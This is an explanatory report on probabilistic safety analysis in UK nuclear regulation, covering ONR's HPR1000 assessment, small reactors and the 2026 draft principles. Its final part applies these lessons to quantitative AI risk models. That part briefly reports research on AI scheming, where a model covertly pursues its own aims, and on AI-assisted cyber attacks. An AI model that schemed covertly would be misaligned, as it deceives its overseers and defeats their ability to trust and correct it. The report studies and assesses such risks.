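The clearest case of the PSA changing the design was the ventilation. Electrical and control equipment gives off heat, so fans have to cool the rooms it is in. The separate safety divisions used the same type of fan, so one cause could stop them all. In the vendor's model, accidents started by the loss of this ventilation made up 32% of the core damage frequency from internal events.

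The same weakness appeared in other buildings. In the spent fuel pool building, a common cause failure of the ventilation fans could stop the pool's cooling pumps. Operators would then have to add water by hand before the fuel was uncovered. Loss of this ventilation system accounted for 58% of the risk of fuel overheating in the pool.

Failure of a third set of fans would add to the risk during shutdown. These fans ventilate a cooling water pumping station, and losing them while the reactor is cold and shut down for maintenance can stop the cooling chain. An operator then has to start the safety injection pumps by hand, whereas at full power the plant responds automatically.

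| State | Days per year | Share of core damage frequency (internal events) | Share per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full power and similar states | 335 | 78% | 0.23% |
| Cold shutdown for maintenance | 4.6 | 14% | 3.05% |

A day in cold shutdown was therefore about thirteen times as risky as a day at power.

Mechanical engineering specialists had noticed the lack of diversity too. The vendor agreed to add different types of fan and more redundancy across many ventilation systems, and ONR confirmed that these changes were in the final design. The vendor then recalculated the core damage frequency from internal events as 1.99 in 10 million a year, a little over half the earlier figure. No initiating fault now contributed more than 13% of the total. The recalculation also removed some cautious assumptions and corrected errors in the model, so the design changes probably account for only part of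 the reduction.

The PSA led to a second change, in the controls that start the emergency diesel generators or the passive cooling system after a loss of grid power. The vendor also planned to redesign the fuel building's lifting equipment and presented evidence that this would rule out the most important dropped loads.

The findings on the UK HPR1000's fans also cast doubt on EDF and AREVA's estimate that ventilation failures would add no more than 6% to the UK EPR's core damage frequency. The estimate may be right for the UK EPR, because the designs differ, but detailed modelling of the UK HPR1000 showed that ventilation can matter considerably.

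### From first query to finding: the control systems

The history of one assessment finding, AF-UKHPR1000-0104, shows how the inspector separated a vendor's competence from its results.

Early in Step 3, the contractor reviewed the vendor's Level 1 method, and the inspector asked the vendor about the control and instrumentation systems, the sensors and computers that detect a fault and start the safety equipment. The vendor replied that it had used a simplified model. The model represented hardware failures only in outline and omitted software failures, so the control systems seemed to contribute almost nothing to the risk.

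The inspector treated this as a significant gap and raised a regulatory observation at the start of Step 4. It asked the vendor to:

- identify every computer-based system that belonged in the PSA
- explain how it would model them
- justify the failure data and the standards it relied on
- deal with dependencies and common cause failures

The vendor hired a British contractor to help write a new method for modelling hardware and software failures. The inspector and a control and instrumentation specialist discussed it with both companies as they worked, then reviewed the result. The method listed the ways hardware and software could fail, showed how each would enter the fault trees, and included sensitivity studies for software. The vendor tried it on three systems that were important to the risk. The inspector examined in detail the system that automatically starts safety equipment, checked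 the other two for consistency, and judged the method acceptable.

The inspector closed the observation because the vendor had answered it. But the vendor had not finished designing the control systems, so it could not yet apply the method to the whole plant, and the inspector still could not tell how much these systems contributed to the total risk. The finding therefore requires the future licensee to include hardware and software failures explicitly in Levels 1 and 2 of the probabilistic safety analysis, for all types of initiating fault and all operating states.

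An example shows why this gap could matter. The vendor expects a total loss of the main feedwater supply about 0.04 times a year. The reactor's computerised protection system would respond, and a separate system built without software would back it up. The failure probabilities here are invented, and the example assumes that nothing else would save the core:

| If the protection software fails once in 10,000 demands | Core damage (in 10 million a year) |
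|---|---|
| The backup then fails once in 1,000 times | 0.04 |
| The backup then fails once in 10 times, because of a shared weakness | 4 |

In the second case, this one sequence would double the vendor's total of 3.85 for internal events. The vendor can rule out such a shared weakness only by analysing the finished design.

Leaving this analysis to a licensee was reasonable, since a PSA of systems that did not yet exist would have been guesswork. But it weakens the claim that the design's risk is well understood. There is also the usual danger that the licensee will finish the analysis after ordering the control systems.

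### Figures that looked too good

The inspector questioned several figures that seemed low, including the vendor's assumption, based on engineering experience, that the seals on the main coolant pumps would fail once in 10,000 demands. When asked for evidence, the vendor explained that the seals were a modern type and showed that the core damage frequency would rise by only 11% if they failed a hundred times more often. The inspector accepted the assumption because it had little effect on the core damage frequency.

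Much of the component data came from Chinese plants. Electric pumps there had failed to start 22 times in 120,444 attempts, less than a quarter of the American rate. The vendor argued that the sample was large and that the UK HPR1000 would probably have Chinese pumps. The inspector agreed, but said a licensee would have to review such data if it bought, built or ran the equipment differently. The Chinese database had no records for one type of standby diesel generator, so the vendor used the American figure of about 3 failures in 100 attempts.

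Human error was harder to settle. The vendor recalculated the core damage frequency from internal events with every human error given the same probability:

| Probability of every human error | Core damage frequency |
|---|---|
| 1 | More than once a year |
| 0.1 | Once in 380 years |
| 0.01 | Once in 590,000 years |
| 0.001 | Once in 3.4 million years |

Cutting the probability of human error from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the accident frequency by a factor of about 1,500. This suggests that at those values most of the accidents involve three or more human errors. The result therefore depends on whether one error makes the next more likely, which the vendor analysed separately.

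The inspector found the calculations adequate but noted that the timings were assumptions and that qualitative understanding of the operators' tasks was "largely absent from the safety case". For example, the vendor estimated a 3 in 10,000 chance that staff would fail to start portable air conditioners after the control room's cooling had failed, which is very low for a task that nobody had yet studied in a real plant. If the true figure were ten times higher, it could have added more than a third to the original core damage frequency from internal events. The fan changes made this action less important.

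### What could wait

The inspector accepted several other gaps, each for a particular reason:

| Gap | Why the inspector accepted it |
|---|---|
| No earthquake PSA of this design | It depends on the site, and a study based on Fangchenggang 3 gave enough insight for now |
| No cable layout for the fire analysis | Designers settle it later, and the vendor used the layout of Fangchenggang 3 |
| No final maintenance plan | A study showed little effect on the results |
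| Fuel overheating in a transfer cask left out | The storage facility was still a concept, and staff would move casks only about three times a year |
| Flood barriers assumed never to fail at random | The inspector found that the effect on the risk would be small |
| Success criteria hard to trace to calculations | The vendor traced them fully for two important accidents, which showed that the calculations existed |

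ONR's graded approach worked because there was usually some evidence about how large the gap might be. The evidence was weakest for the transfer cask, where the inspector relied on an expectation that the risk was low. The vendor listed the fault for analysis once the storage facility has been designed.

Inspectors in other disciplines could raise findings even where the PSA showed a low risk. According to the vendor, a large break in a main coolant pipe contributes only 0.26% of the core damage frequency from internal events. The fuel inspector still raised a finding, because the vendor had not shown, with the confidence that deterministic analysis needs, that the fuel would stay in a shape that water could cool. The PSA inspector agreed that ONR could accept the design in the meantime, partly because the risk was so low.

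Regulators had found similar weaknesses in fire analysis, shutdown analysis and success criteria in earlier assessments. The UK HPR1000's vendor corrected more of them before its assessment ended than earlier vendors had, including weaknesses in the analysis of fires during shutdown, but only after ONR had asked for a complete revision of the fire model.

### Small modular reactors

Small modular reactors produce less power than conventional reactors, and their designers intend to have much of each unit built in factories. Three have entered design assessment since 2022: the Rolls-Royce SMR and Holtec's SMR-300, which are pressurised water reactors, and GE Vernova Hitachi's BWRX-300, a boiling water reactor. ONR now divides the assessment into three steps and gives final acceptance only after the third, when inspectors examine the detailed evidence. The Rolls-Royce SMR began assessment in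 April 2022 and entered the third step in July 2024. GE Vernova Hitachi and Holtec each applied for only the first two steps.

A favourable opinion after two steps gives little assurance about a PSA's numbers. At that stage inspectors can judge whether the vendor has chosen suitable methods and a wide enough scope. The omission of software failures from the UK HPR1000's PSA was discovered in the old Step 3, and inspectors spent most of Step 4 getting the vendor to correct its fire analysis, data and human error estimates. The AP1000's PSA had also passed Step 2 before inspectors found its main faults.

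Vendors of small reactors also lack a nearly finished plant of the same design to borrow from. CGN filled many of the gaps in the UK HPR1000 analysis with cable routes, maintenance plans and earthquake insights from Fangchenggang 3. None of the three small designs has an operating plant, so their analysts have to assume more, and inspectors have less to check the assumptions against.

Existing reactors will provide reliability data for ordinary pumps and valves, but not for new components. CGN had recorded 17 failures in 233,620 demands on check valves, or about 7 per 100,000. If a vendor tests a new type of valve 1,000 times without a failure, it can be 95% confident only that the valve fails less than about 3 times in 1,000. That limit is about forty times CGN's recorded rate.

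The UK HPR1000 has a passive system for removing heat, but its PSA relies on that system mostly after the pumped emergency feedwater has failed. The BWRX-300 relies on natural circulation even in normal operation, and on passive cooling after a shutdown, so its PSA depends far more on how reliable its passive systems are.

Finally, owners are likely to build small reactors in groups. The government has chosen Wylfa, on Anglesey, for the first three Rolls-Royce units. All three would share one Target 9 objective, which a single UK HPR1000, a much larger reactor, missed. Smaller cores should help, because each contains less radioactive material, so some releases would fall below the threshold of 100 deaths. But a storm or a software fault could affect all three at once, which a PSA of a single unit would not show.

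## 2025–2026: the redrafted principles and the dispute over proportionality

The government wants Britain to build reactors such as those planned for Wylfa faster and more cheaply. In January 2025 the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, commissioned an independent Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce to review how the country regulates civil and defence nuclear work. The Taskforce, chaired by John Fingleton, an economist who used to run the Office of Fair Trading, concluded that regulators and dutyholders were too cautious. ONR was already redrafting its Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs) when the Taskforce published its final report.

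### The Taskforce's complaint

The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's interim report (2025) found that many people in the sector wanted regulators and dutyholders to rethink how they apply ALARP. The way regulators and dutyholders interpreted "reasonably practicable" encouraged risk aversion and made people reluctant to challenge decisions. The Taskforce also said it would not recommend anything that diminished safety.

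The final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, followed in November with 47 recommendations. The Taskforce argued that people applying ALARP concentrate on reducing one risk in one place and often neglect cost, delay and national priorities. For example, if engineers spend two extra years reducing a small risk from the crane that will empty an old waste store, the waste stays in the store for those two years, which may be a much larger risk. The Taskforce found that nobody takes an overall view of such trade-offs, and that the problem is clearest in defence.

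According to The Construction Index's *Nuclear taskforce calls for regulatory reform*, the Taskforce's final report blamed some high costs on bespoke bolts and cranes where ordinary commercial ones would have done. The Taskforce wanted safety cases to be documents that dutyholders use, rather than paper exercises for regulatory approval. It also recommended that the government, not individual regulators, define how much nuclear risk is tolerable.

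ONR had already conceded part of this in its *Response to the Nuclear Task Force Interim Report* (2025), where it said that dutyholders rarely challenge its decisions and cited a review of its culture that it had commissioned from Alliance Manchester Business School in 2023. The reviewers found ONR professional and independent, but inclined towards perfectionism and risk aversion. ONR defended its independence and pointed out that it had judged the UK EPR's French design standards broadly acceptable. In its corporate plan for 2026/27, ONR says that safety remains "paramount" but that it must "embrace working differently".

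### The government's reply

The government accepted the recommendations in principle in November 2025. It also issued nine principles for applying ALARP, which it had written with regulators and industry, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK reforms nuclear regulation*. Its detailed reply, *Building our nuclear nation*, followed in March 2026.

The government says that HSE's 1988 tolerability framework is sound, but that the nuclear sector's interpretation of it has "drifted" towards excessive caution. It therefore promised an expert panel that would report by June 2026. The panel would compare ONR's approach with those of other regulators in the UK and abroad, and consider whether ONR should derive numerical targets from the framework at all. It would not review the framework itself, the legal dose limits or the standard assumption that cancer risk is proportional to dose,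 even at very low doses.

The panel's most important question for PSA is whether the government should direct ONR to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP, unless there are compelling reasons not to. At present, the legal duty to reduce risk continues below that level, and the calculated risk determines only how much attention inspectors give the plant. Under such a direction, ONR would normally also use the calculated risk to decide whether the owner had met that duty.

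The UK government also plans to define gross disproportion in regulations under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act, and intended to finish them by the end of 2026. A fixed disproportion factor would remove one source of dispute, but the government has not said whether the definition will include a number. Even if it does, whether a safety measure is grossly disproportionate will still depend on the accident frequency, which is often just as uncertain.

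Two other changes affect probabilistic safety analysis indirectly. The government wants safety cases to be short, practical statements, with new methods in place by summer 2027. It will also legislate to let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth in its decisions.

### Is the regulation too cautious?

The government's main numerical example is a dose of 0.02 millisieverts (mSv) a year to a member of the public. It describes this as ONR's target and calls it overly conservative because the average person in Britain receives 2.6 mSv a year from all sources. It says the figure leads regulators to impose upgrades "where there are no health benefits".

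In the 2014 SAPs, 0.02 mSv is the basic safety objective (BSO) for a person off the site in normal operation. At a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, it corresponds to a risk of 1 in a million a year, the same as HSE's broadly acceptable level. The government accepts that risk is proportional to dose, so it can't consistently claim that reducing such doses has no benefit. But the benefit is very small. Suppose an upgrade would cut the dose to 100 neighbours from 0.1 to 0.02 mSv a year for 60 years:

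100 people × 0.00008 sieverts × 5% per sievert × 60 years = 0.024 deaths

Assuming that preventing a death is worth £2 million, the upgrade is worth £48,000. With Locke's factor of 2 for low risks to the public, the owner would have to spend at most about £100,000. Spending £10 million would go far beyond what the legal test requires. The example therefore supports the complaint that people misapply ALARP, but it doesn't show that the test or the objective is wrong.

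The best evidence of excessive caution is the review of ONR's culture, because ONR commissioned and published it. Neither the review nor the dose example shows how much the caution costs. The Taskforce estimated that its reforms could save tens of billions of pounds in decommissioning alone, according to the UK government's *Taskforce calls for radical reset of nuclear regulation in UK* (2025), but those reforms cover far more than ALARP.

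*Nuclear options*, from the communications consultancy SEC Newgate, argues that headlines about weaker protection could turn people against new stations. In its research, only 26% of people would accept a reactor near them. Nail (2025), in the law firm commentary *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, points out that one recommendation has important consequences well beyond the nuclear industry. The 1974 Act applies to all employers, so a definition written with reactors in mind could affect a factory or a building site. *A radical reset*, from Manchester University's Dalton Nuclear Institute, says there has been little detail on how to put the recommendations into practice.

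ONR's past assessments also give a reason to be careful about reducing analysis, because it took detailed modelling to reveal the weakness of the UK HPR1000's fans. However, fewer and better reports would have helped inspectors assess the UK EPR. The government's plan would do little harm if dutyholders cut repetitive text, but considerable harm if they cut modelling.

### From objectives to regulatory focus levels

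ONR began reviewing the SAPs in September 2025 and initially planned to publish the new edition in summer 2026. ONR (2025) described a first phase of planning and specialist revision, followed by "artificial intelligence (AI)-enhanced drafting" and then consultation. ONR published the draft on 27 July 2026, while still waiting for the expert panel's findings.

| Subject | 2014 edition | 2026 draft |
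|---|---|---|
| Name for the figures | Numerical targets | Risk indicators |
| Lower figure | Basic safety objective (BSO) | Regulatory focus level (RFL) |
| What inspectors do below it | Need not seek improvements | Should not seek improvements, if the estimate is credible |
| Risk of death from accidents | Target 5 on the site, Target 7 off it | Risk Indicator 5 for both, same figures |
| Frequency of accidents by dose | Targets 6 and 8 | Risk Indicators 6 and 8, same figures |
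| Accidents that kill 100 or more people | Target 9 | Risk Indicator 9, same figures |
| Lower figure, normal operation, person off the site | 0.02 mSv a year | 0.1 mSv a year |
| Lower figure, normal operation, employee who does not work with radiation | 0.1 mSv a year | 0.5 mSv a year |
| Lower figure, design basis faults, off the site | 0.01 mSv | 0.1 mSv |
| Lower figure, design basis faults, on the site | 0.1 mSv | 0.5 mSv |
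| Principles on PSA | FA.10 to FA.14 | PSA.1 to PSA.5 |

The upper figure, the basic safety level (BSL), keeps its name, while the lower figure is now called the RFL. ONR says that the new name shows where the regulator should direct its attention, and that RFLs "are not targets for dutyholders". The change removes the word "objective", which had encouraged designers to aim for the lower figure, but they may continue to do so because the commercial reason remains.

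ONR raised the lower figures for normal operation and design basis faults but left those for accidents unchanged. It set the new off-site figure for normal operation, 0.1 mSv a year, after considering doses around existing sites, modern designs and the accuracy of measuring such small doses. At 5% per sievert, that dose gives an annual risk of 5 in a million. The draft still describes the RFL as the boundary of the broadly acceptable region, which ONR puts at 1 in a million, so the two no longer match for normal operation, though they still do in Risk Indicator 5.

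The higher design basis figures also affect which faults analysts study. Under the draft, inspectors should not treat a fault as significant if its dose would be below the RFL, which is 0.1 mSv off-site. With the 2014 figure of 0.01 mSv, the same rule would include faults with doses ten times smaller. The change should make little difference to comparisons with Risk Indicator 8, because its lowest band also starts at 0.1 mSv.

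Merging Targets 5 and 7 into Risk Indicator 5 changes no figures, but the new wording leaves unclear whether the indicator applies to each reactor separately or to the whole site. Both targets covered all accidents at a site, whereas Risk Indicator 5 refers only to "accidents". If each of three reactors at Wylfa gave a neighbour a risk of 0.5 in a million a year, each would be below the RFL, but the site's total of 1.5 in a million would be above it. ONR could settle this by restoring the words "at the site", which it kept in Risk Indicator 9.

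### When the figure decides where inspectors stop

ONR tells inspectors in the draft not to target effort below an RFL, provided that "the estimation of risk is credible". They should confine themselves to assessing the level of risk and the basis of the dutyholder's arguments. This makes it more valuable for a dutyholder to have a figure just below the RFL, and there are several ways to get one. Suppose that a plant's accidents above 1,000 mSv have a mean frequency of 1.2 in a million a year, against an RFL of 1 in a million:

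| What the owner does | New figure (in a million a year) | Is the plant safer? |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces a diesel generator with a different make | 0.8 | Yes |
| Replaces a cautious earthquake estimate with a realistic one | 0.8 | No, but the figure is more accurate |
| Leaves shutdown faults out of the model | 0.8 | No, and the figure is too low |
| Reports the median instead of the mean, with an error factor of 10 | 0.45 | No, and the figure is too low |

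An inspector can tell these apart only by examining the model. The UK EPR is an example of the problem, since its result for Target 9 was only just below the objective and left out earthquakes. Under the draft, inspectors' ability to ask for further improvements to such a design would depend on whether they accepted an estimate without earthquakes as credible.

The passage on RFLs does not include a test of credibility, so inspectors will have to find one in the rest of the SAPs and in the guides. PSA.1 to PSA.5 cover largely the same topics as the principles they replace, including scope, screening and uncertainty. Under PSA.1, the dutyholder should carry out a Level 3 PSA where an accident could have the societal consequences that Risk Indicator 9 covers.

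ONR also expects a PSA to be detailed enough for its intended use. A model that helps rank maintenance jobs may therefore not be good enough to show that a plant is below an RFL, especially if the margin is small. If artificial intelligence has substantially influenced the analysis in a safety case, the owner should say so.

Other parts of the draft allow less calculation. Under RF.1, inspectors should not always expect a detailed calculation. Dutyholders should choose their own risk metrics, and inspectors should use those where possible to avoid extra work. This is sensible for a small store, but a reactor dutyholder might offer only a core damage frequency, from which an inspector cannot work out the risk to someone living nearby.

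ONR also responds to the complaint about compounded conservatism. It still expects dutyholders to offset uncertainty with conservatism, but suggests they consider its cumulative effect across the design and the analysis. For a PSA, this supports the long-standing preference for best estimates.

### Periods of higher risk

Under principle RF.2, "Time at risk", a dutyholder may let the risk rise temporarily if it assesses and justifies the increase. Annual averages can hide such periods. Suppose a repair takes three days, during which a serious accident would happen at a rate of 1 in 100 a year, a hundred times the BSL of 1 in 10,000. Averaged over the year, the repair adds only about 0.8 in 10,000, so the annual figure could still be below the BSL. If the dutyholder did the repair every second year, the average would halve, although each repair would be just as dangerous.

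ONR therefore expects the dutyholder to offer more than calculated figures, and not to depend on spreading the risk across a longer time. A short duration can support the justification but cannot be the only argument. A dutyholder should not change how often it does a job simply to improve the annual figure. It should have suitable controls, a way to reverse the work or recover if something goes wrong, and a way to monitor the plant, such as a risk monitor.

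Old waste stores are the clearest case for accepting a higher risk temporarily. Mike Finnerty of ONR told a UK parliamentary committee that doing nothing about Sellafield's legacy ponds and silos is not acceptable, because they are ageing and the risk keeps rising. As an invented example, suppose a silo left alone would have accidents at a rate of 50 per million years. Emptying it raises the rate to 200 per million years during the work and cuts it to 1 afterwards.

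| Option | Chance of an accident over 20 years (in a million) |
|---|---|
| Leave the waste where it is | 1,000 |
| Empty the silo in two years | 418 |
| Empty the silo in five years | 1,015 |

The owner should empty the silo. If the accident would give someone off the site more than 1,000 mSv, the risk would be twice the BSL for two years, but emptying the silo would still be the right choice. If the work overran to five years, the benefit would disappear, at least over this period. ONR warns inspectors to be cautious when a dutyholder keeps extending the period because it has not finished the work. The calculation also understates the risk of leaving the waste in place, because it assumes that the silo does not deteriorate.

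### Practical elimination

Principle KP.3 concerns the worst accidents. ONR expects the safety case to help show that sequences which could lead to a large or early release are "practically eliminated". A release is large if people off the site would need protective measures with no limit in time or area, and early if it would happen before anyone could put the necessary measures in place.

Some sequences are physically impossible. For example, hydrogen from damaged fuel cannot burn in a containment that holds only nitrogen. To show that a sequence is extremely unlikely, the dutyholder needs deterministic arguments, a PSA with extremely low frequencies, and suitable measures at the first four levels of defence in depth, which run from preventing faults to controlling a severe accident. The fifth level, the emergency response to a release, does not count towards the demonstration.

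Requiring both kinds of argument protects against errors like the illustrative plant's analysts overlooking a shared battery. An engineer checking whether the diesels and the backup cooling were independent barriers would have had to ask what each needed to start. Engineers can overlook a battery too, but the two methods are unlikely to fail in the same way every time.

KP.3 has no frequency attached, so a reactor could be below every RFL and still not meet KP.3. Inspectors would then have grounds to ask for a better demonstration, even though under the risk framework they should not seek improvements. They could reconcile the two by asking for evidence first, and for new equipment only if the evidence showed that the frequency was not credible. It would help if ONR said so in the final text. ONR accepts that the full demonstration may be disproportionate for some facilities.

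### The consultation

ONR asked whether the revised risk framework suited regulatory decisions and innovative designs, and whether the new RFLs made regulation more proportionate at very low doses. According to ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles consultation 2026* (2026), ONR would publish its response after the consultation closed in September. Inspectors continue to use the 2014 edition until the final principles, planned for December, take effect.

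The final text may soon change, because an update is to follow the expert panel's findings and ONR says it is open to another revision after 2026. If the panel recommends treating broadly acceptable risks as ALARP, ONR will have to decide whether the RFLs can serve as the threshold for them. ONR drafted the RFLs to guide its own inspectors, and it says in the draft that the framework has no legal status. Starmer's government set the timetable for the wider reforms, and Andy Burnham has since become Prime Minister.

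## What the nuclear practice implies for quantitative models of AI risk

Under ONR's 2026 draft, a calculated risk estimate, if credible, would help determine when inspectors stop asking for improvements. Governments have also begun to ask developers of the most capable AI models for risk estimates, but have said little about what would make them credible. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI are expected to model and estimate large-scale risks with "state of the art" methods. The Code does not define these methods, and researchers do not agree on them.

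### How AI developers judge risk now

Most leading developers set capability thresholds, test new models against them, and add safeguards if a model crosses one. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists incident records and expert judgement, alongside capability tests, as the main evidence that assessors use. In ONR's terms, capability tests measure hazard (the potential for harm) rather than risk (the chance of that harm).

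The thresholds can be hard to apply. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic judged its model Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed the threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. It concluded that Opus 4.7 did not pass a higher threshold, for novel weapons, but conceded that many models already would on a literal reading. The verdict therefore depended on what Anthropic had meant by the threshold. ONR's phrase "suitable and sufficient" is just as vague, but ONR has a long guide that explains it to inspectors, and the dutyholder does not decide what it means.

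Researchers have also proposed safety cases for AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) compares them with safety cases in nuclear power and other industries, where people must decide how much remaining risk to tolerate. It cites an argument by OpenAI and Apollo Research that a training method cut scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. An inspector would want to know what the percentages measure, whether the test conditions resemble real use, and how much harm any remaining scheming could do.

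Some researchers attach probabilities to the claims in a safety case. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that high confidence in the conclusion then requires extremely high confidence in every claim that supports it. If the conclusion needs twenty independent claims to be true, 99% confidence in each gives only about 82% confidence in the conclusion.

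### A model of AI-assisted cyber attacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated harm directly. They modelled nine kinds of cyber attack, from phishing emails sent by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, they calculated the expected damage per year:

attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack

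The attacker has to complete several steps, such as getting into a network and moving between its computers, so the probability of success is itself the product of each step's probability. The arithmetic is the same as for a minimal cut set, with the attacker's successes in place of the plant's failures.

The team estimated each factor first for attackers without useful AI, and then for attackers whose AI could solve progressively harder test problems. These numbers are invented:

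| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 25 |
| Probability of success | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $60 million |

The total triples even though no factor rises by more than 60%. A developer who tested only whether AI makes each attack more likely to succeed would miss most of the increase.

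With the best AI of late 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor accounted for most of the change across the nine. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. The questions ONR's inspectors ask about a PSA help to show how far these results can be trusted.

### What the model leaves out

Murray and colleagues chose scenarios that were realistic and, where possible, historically common. They also included only scenarios where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. This saves work, but it weakens their finding that AI raises the risk in most scenarios.

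The model assumes that attackers have full use of the AI despite its developer's safeguards, and that defenders do not improve their protection in response. Both assumptions make the risk look higher. The model also does not cover entirely new kinds of attack or separately analyse rare, extremely damaging ones, which makes the risk look lower. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Hitachi-GE's first analysis of the UK ABWR had a similar mixture of choices that raised and lowered the apparent risk, and ONR replied that it could not understand the risk without a full PSA.

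A full analysis may be impossible for AI because there is no agreed list of the ways AI could cause harm. When a reactor's PSA does not cover shutdown, by contrast, inspectors know what is missing and can allow for it. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, conclude that many current models may give only a lower bound on risk. A lower bound can help in comparing safeguards, but it cannot show that the risk is below a threshold.

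*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) offers a more systematic search for hazards. Assessors using Jackson and colleagues' method work through categories of an AI system's abilities, knowledge, access to the outside world and areas of impact, then estimate each risk in broad bands. Murray and Barrett's team thought this approach could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Nuclear analysts solve that problem by screening out scenarios, but they can usually estimate how much risk they have excluded.

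### Whether it represents real attacks

In the model, an attacker either succeeds or fails at each step. A burglary counts as a success even if the burglar leaves fingerprints that may help the defender later. If an attacker has to break into several computers in turn, the experts give one probability for the whole sequence.

The link between the tests and the attacks is weaker. The team measured AI ability with Cybench, a set of 40 competition puzzles on subjects such as cryptography and software exploitation, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. Neither tests whether AI can deceive people, yet phishing, which depends on deception, had the largest estimated increase in risk from the AI then available. The estimate may still be right, because language models do write convincing emails, but the test scores provide little evidence for it. ONR objected to a milder version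 of this problem when the UK EPR's analysts borrowed calculations from a Finnish reactor of the same family.

### Where the numbers come from

The baseline figures come from public statistics, case studies and security companies. These sources are poor because attackers publish little about their failures and victims often keep quiet. To estimate the effect of AI, the team asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. In each of two rounds, an expert had to make 50 sets of estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, perhaps because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of ability.

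Human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, the team instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model, to answer as five different imaginary experts. On the ransomware scenario, which Claude also estimated, its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

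Oddly, Claude's estimates also implied that AI reduced the risk in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. This was partly because Claude predicted that current AI would hinder skilled attackers. But Claude's ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowered the mean. As with the reactor frequencies, a narrower range can have a lower mean even if the median stays the same. An inspector would have to ask how much of the apparent benefit came from changes in the attacks and how much from the narrower ranges.

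Jackson and colleagues also object that using AI models to estimate the risks of AI is circular. The models may share blind spots with the systems under assessment, and more capable ones might give biased answers. Human experts also have biases, but there are ways to choose them for their independence.

### Which assumption matters most, and who checked it

Murray and colleagues sampled the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, as PSA analysts do, and found that all four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty. The largest effect came from the choice of estimator, which is not one of the four factors. For small-company ransomware, the human experts predicted a much larger increase in risk than Claude did, at some levels by more than a factor of ten. Sampling within Claude's answers could not reveal this difference, just as sampling could not show whether the illustrative plant needed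 one diesel or two.

ONR suggests that inspectors ask for PSA results with several software failure probabilities. AI analysts could similarly report every scenario with human estimates, AI estimates and deliberately pessimistic ones. Conclusions that held in all three would deserve more trust.

The checking was limited by nuclear standards. One expert reviewed each baseline model, and one reviewed all of Claude's estimates for implausible values. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers who see a finished model may anchor on its numbers, but they explain their assumptions in unusual detail, which lets outsiders challenge individual figures. ONR can also change an assumption itself, because it holds working copies of the reactor models. No AI regulator could easily do this at present. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports a shortage of organisations qualified to audit developers,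 though it notes that demand eventually produced independent laboratories for testing consumer products.

### When a rough figure is enough

A poor estimate can still support a decision if the margin is large. Anterola and colleagues used similar arithmetic to estimate the extra harm if the public could use an AI model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. They compared the result with $1 billion, the damage figure in California's law on catastrophic AI risk. The last two rows below extend their calculation by simple proportion:

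| Assumption | Extra harm ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | 68 |
| Better defences prevent half the extra phishing and common malware | 43 |
| Better defences prevent all of it | 18 |
| Cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion a year, not $500 billion | 14 |
| Both of the last two | 4 |

Every result is above $1 billion, so the conclusion about public access holds under all of these assumptions. The conclusion about access restricted to vetted customers depends on which assumption is right. Restrictions would have to cut the harm to about 1.5% of its level under public access, and nobody has published the data needed to tell whether they do.

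But the comparison has limited value. With a baseline of $500 billion, anything that increased cybercrime by 0.2% would reach California's $1 billion threshold, and a new messaging service might do that. The threshold also applies to a single incident, whereas most of the estimated harm comes from many small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and present their inputs as illustrative judgements. A better-chosen threshold would make their method more useful even if the inputs remained as uncertain.

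### Finding the weak points

PSA is most useful to AI risk modelling as a way to find what contributes most to the risk. Murray and colleagues calculated how much of the increase in successful attacks came from each step. Running malicious code, getting into the network and causing the final damage tended to contribute most, although the pattern varied between scenarios. Security teams could start with those steps even if they don't trust the totals. Like importance measures in a PSA, the ranking is distorted when some estimates are more optimistic or cautious than others, as with Claude's low estimates of quantities.

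Analysts should report the total risk as well as any increase, as the example of biological weapons shows. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to calculate a figure but set out the steps an attacker would have to complete, from planning to release. Suppose AI raises the chance of successful planning from 10% to 50%, while the chance of completing all the laboratory and delivery work stays at 1 in 100,000. The overall chance rises from 1 in a million to 5 in a million. A developer could truthfully describe this as a fivefold increase or as a tiny risk. Which description matters more depends on how many people attempt an attack and how many would die.

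The model also has to include alternative routes. An attacker might obtain a pathogen from a laboratory collection, a patient or the environment, and analysts who model only one route will understate the risk. They would also understate it if they multiplied the probabilities of the steps as though the steps were independent. A group skilled enough to grow a pathogen is probably better at preparing it too, because both steps depend on the group's skill, just as the illustrative plant's diesels and backup cooling both depended on one battery.

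### Pumps do not adapt

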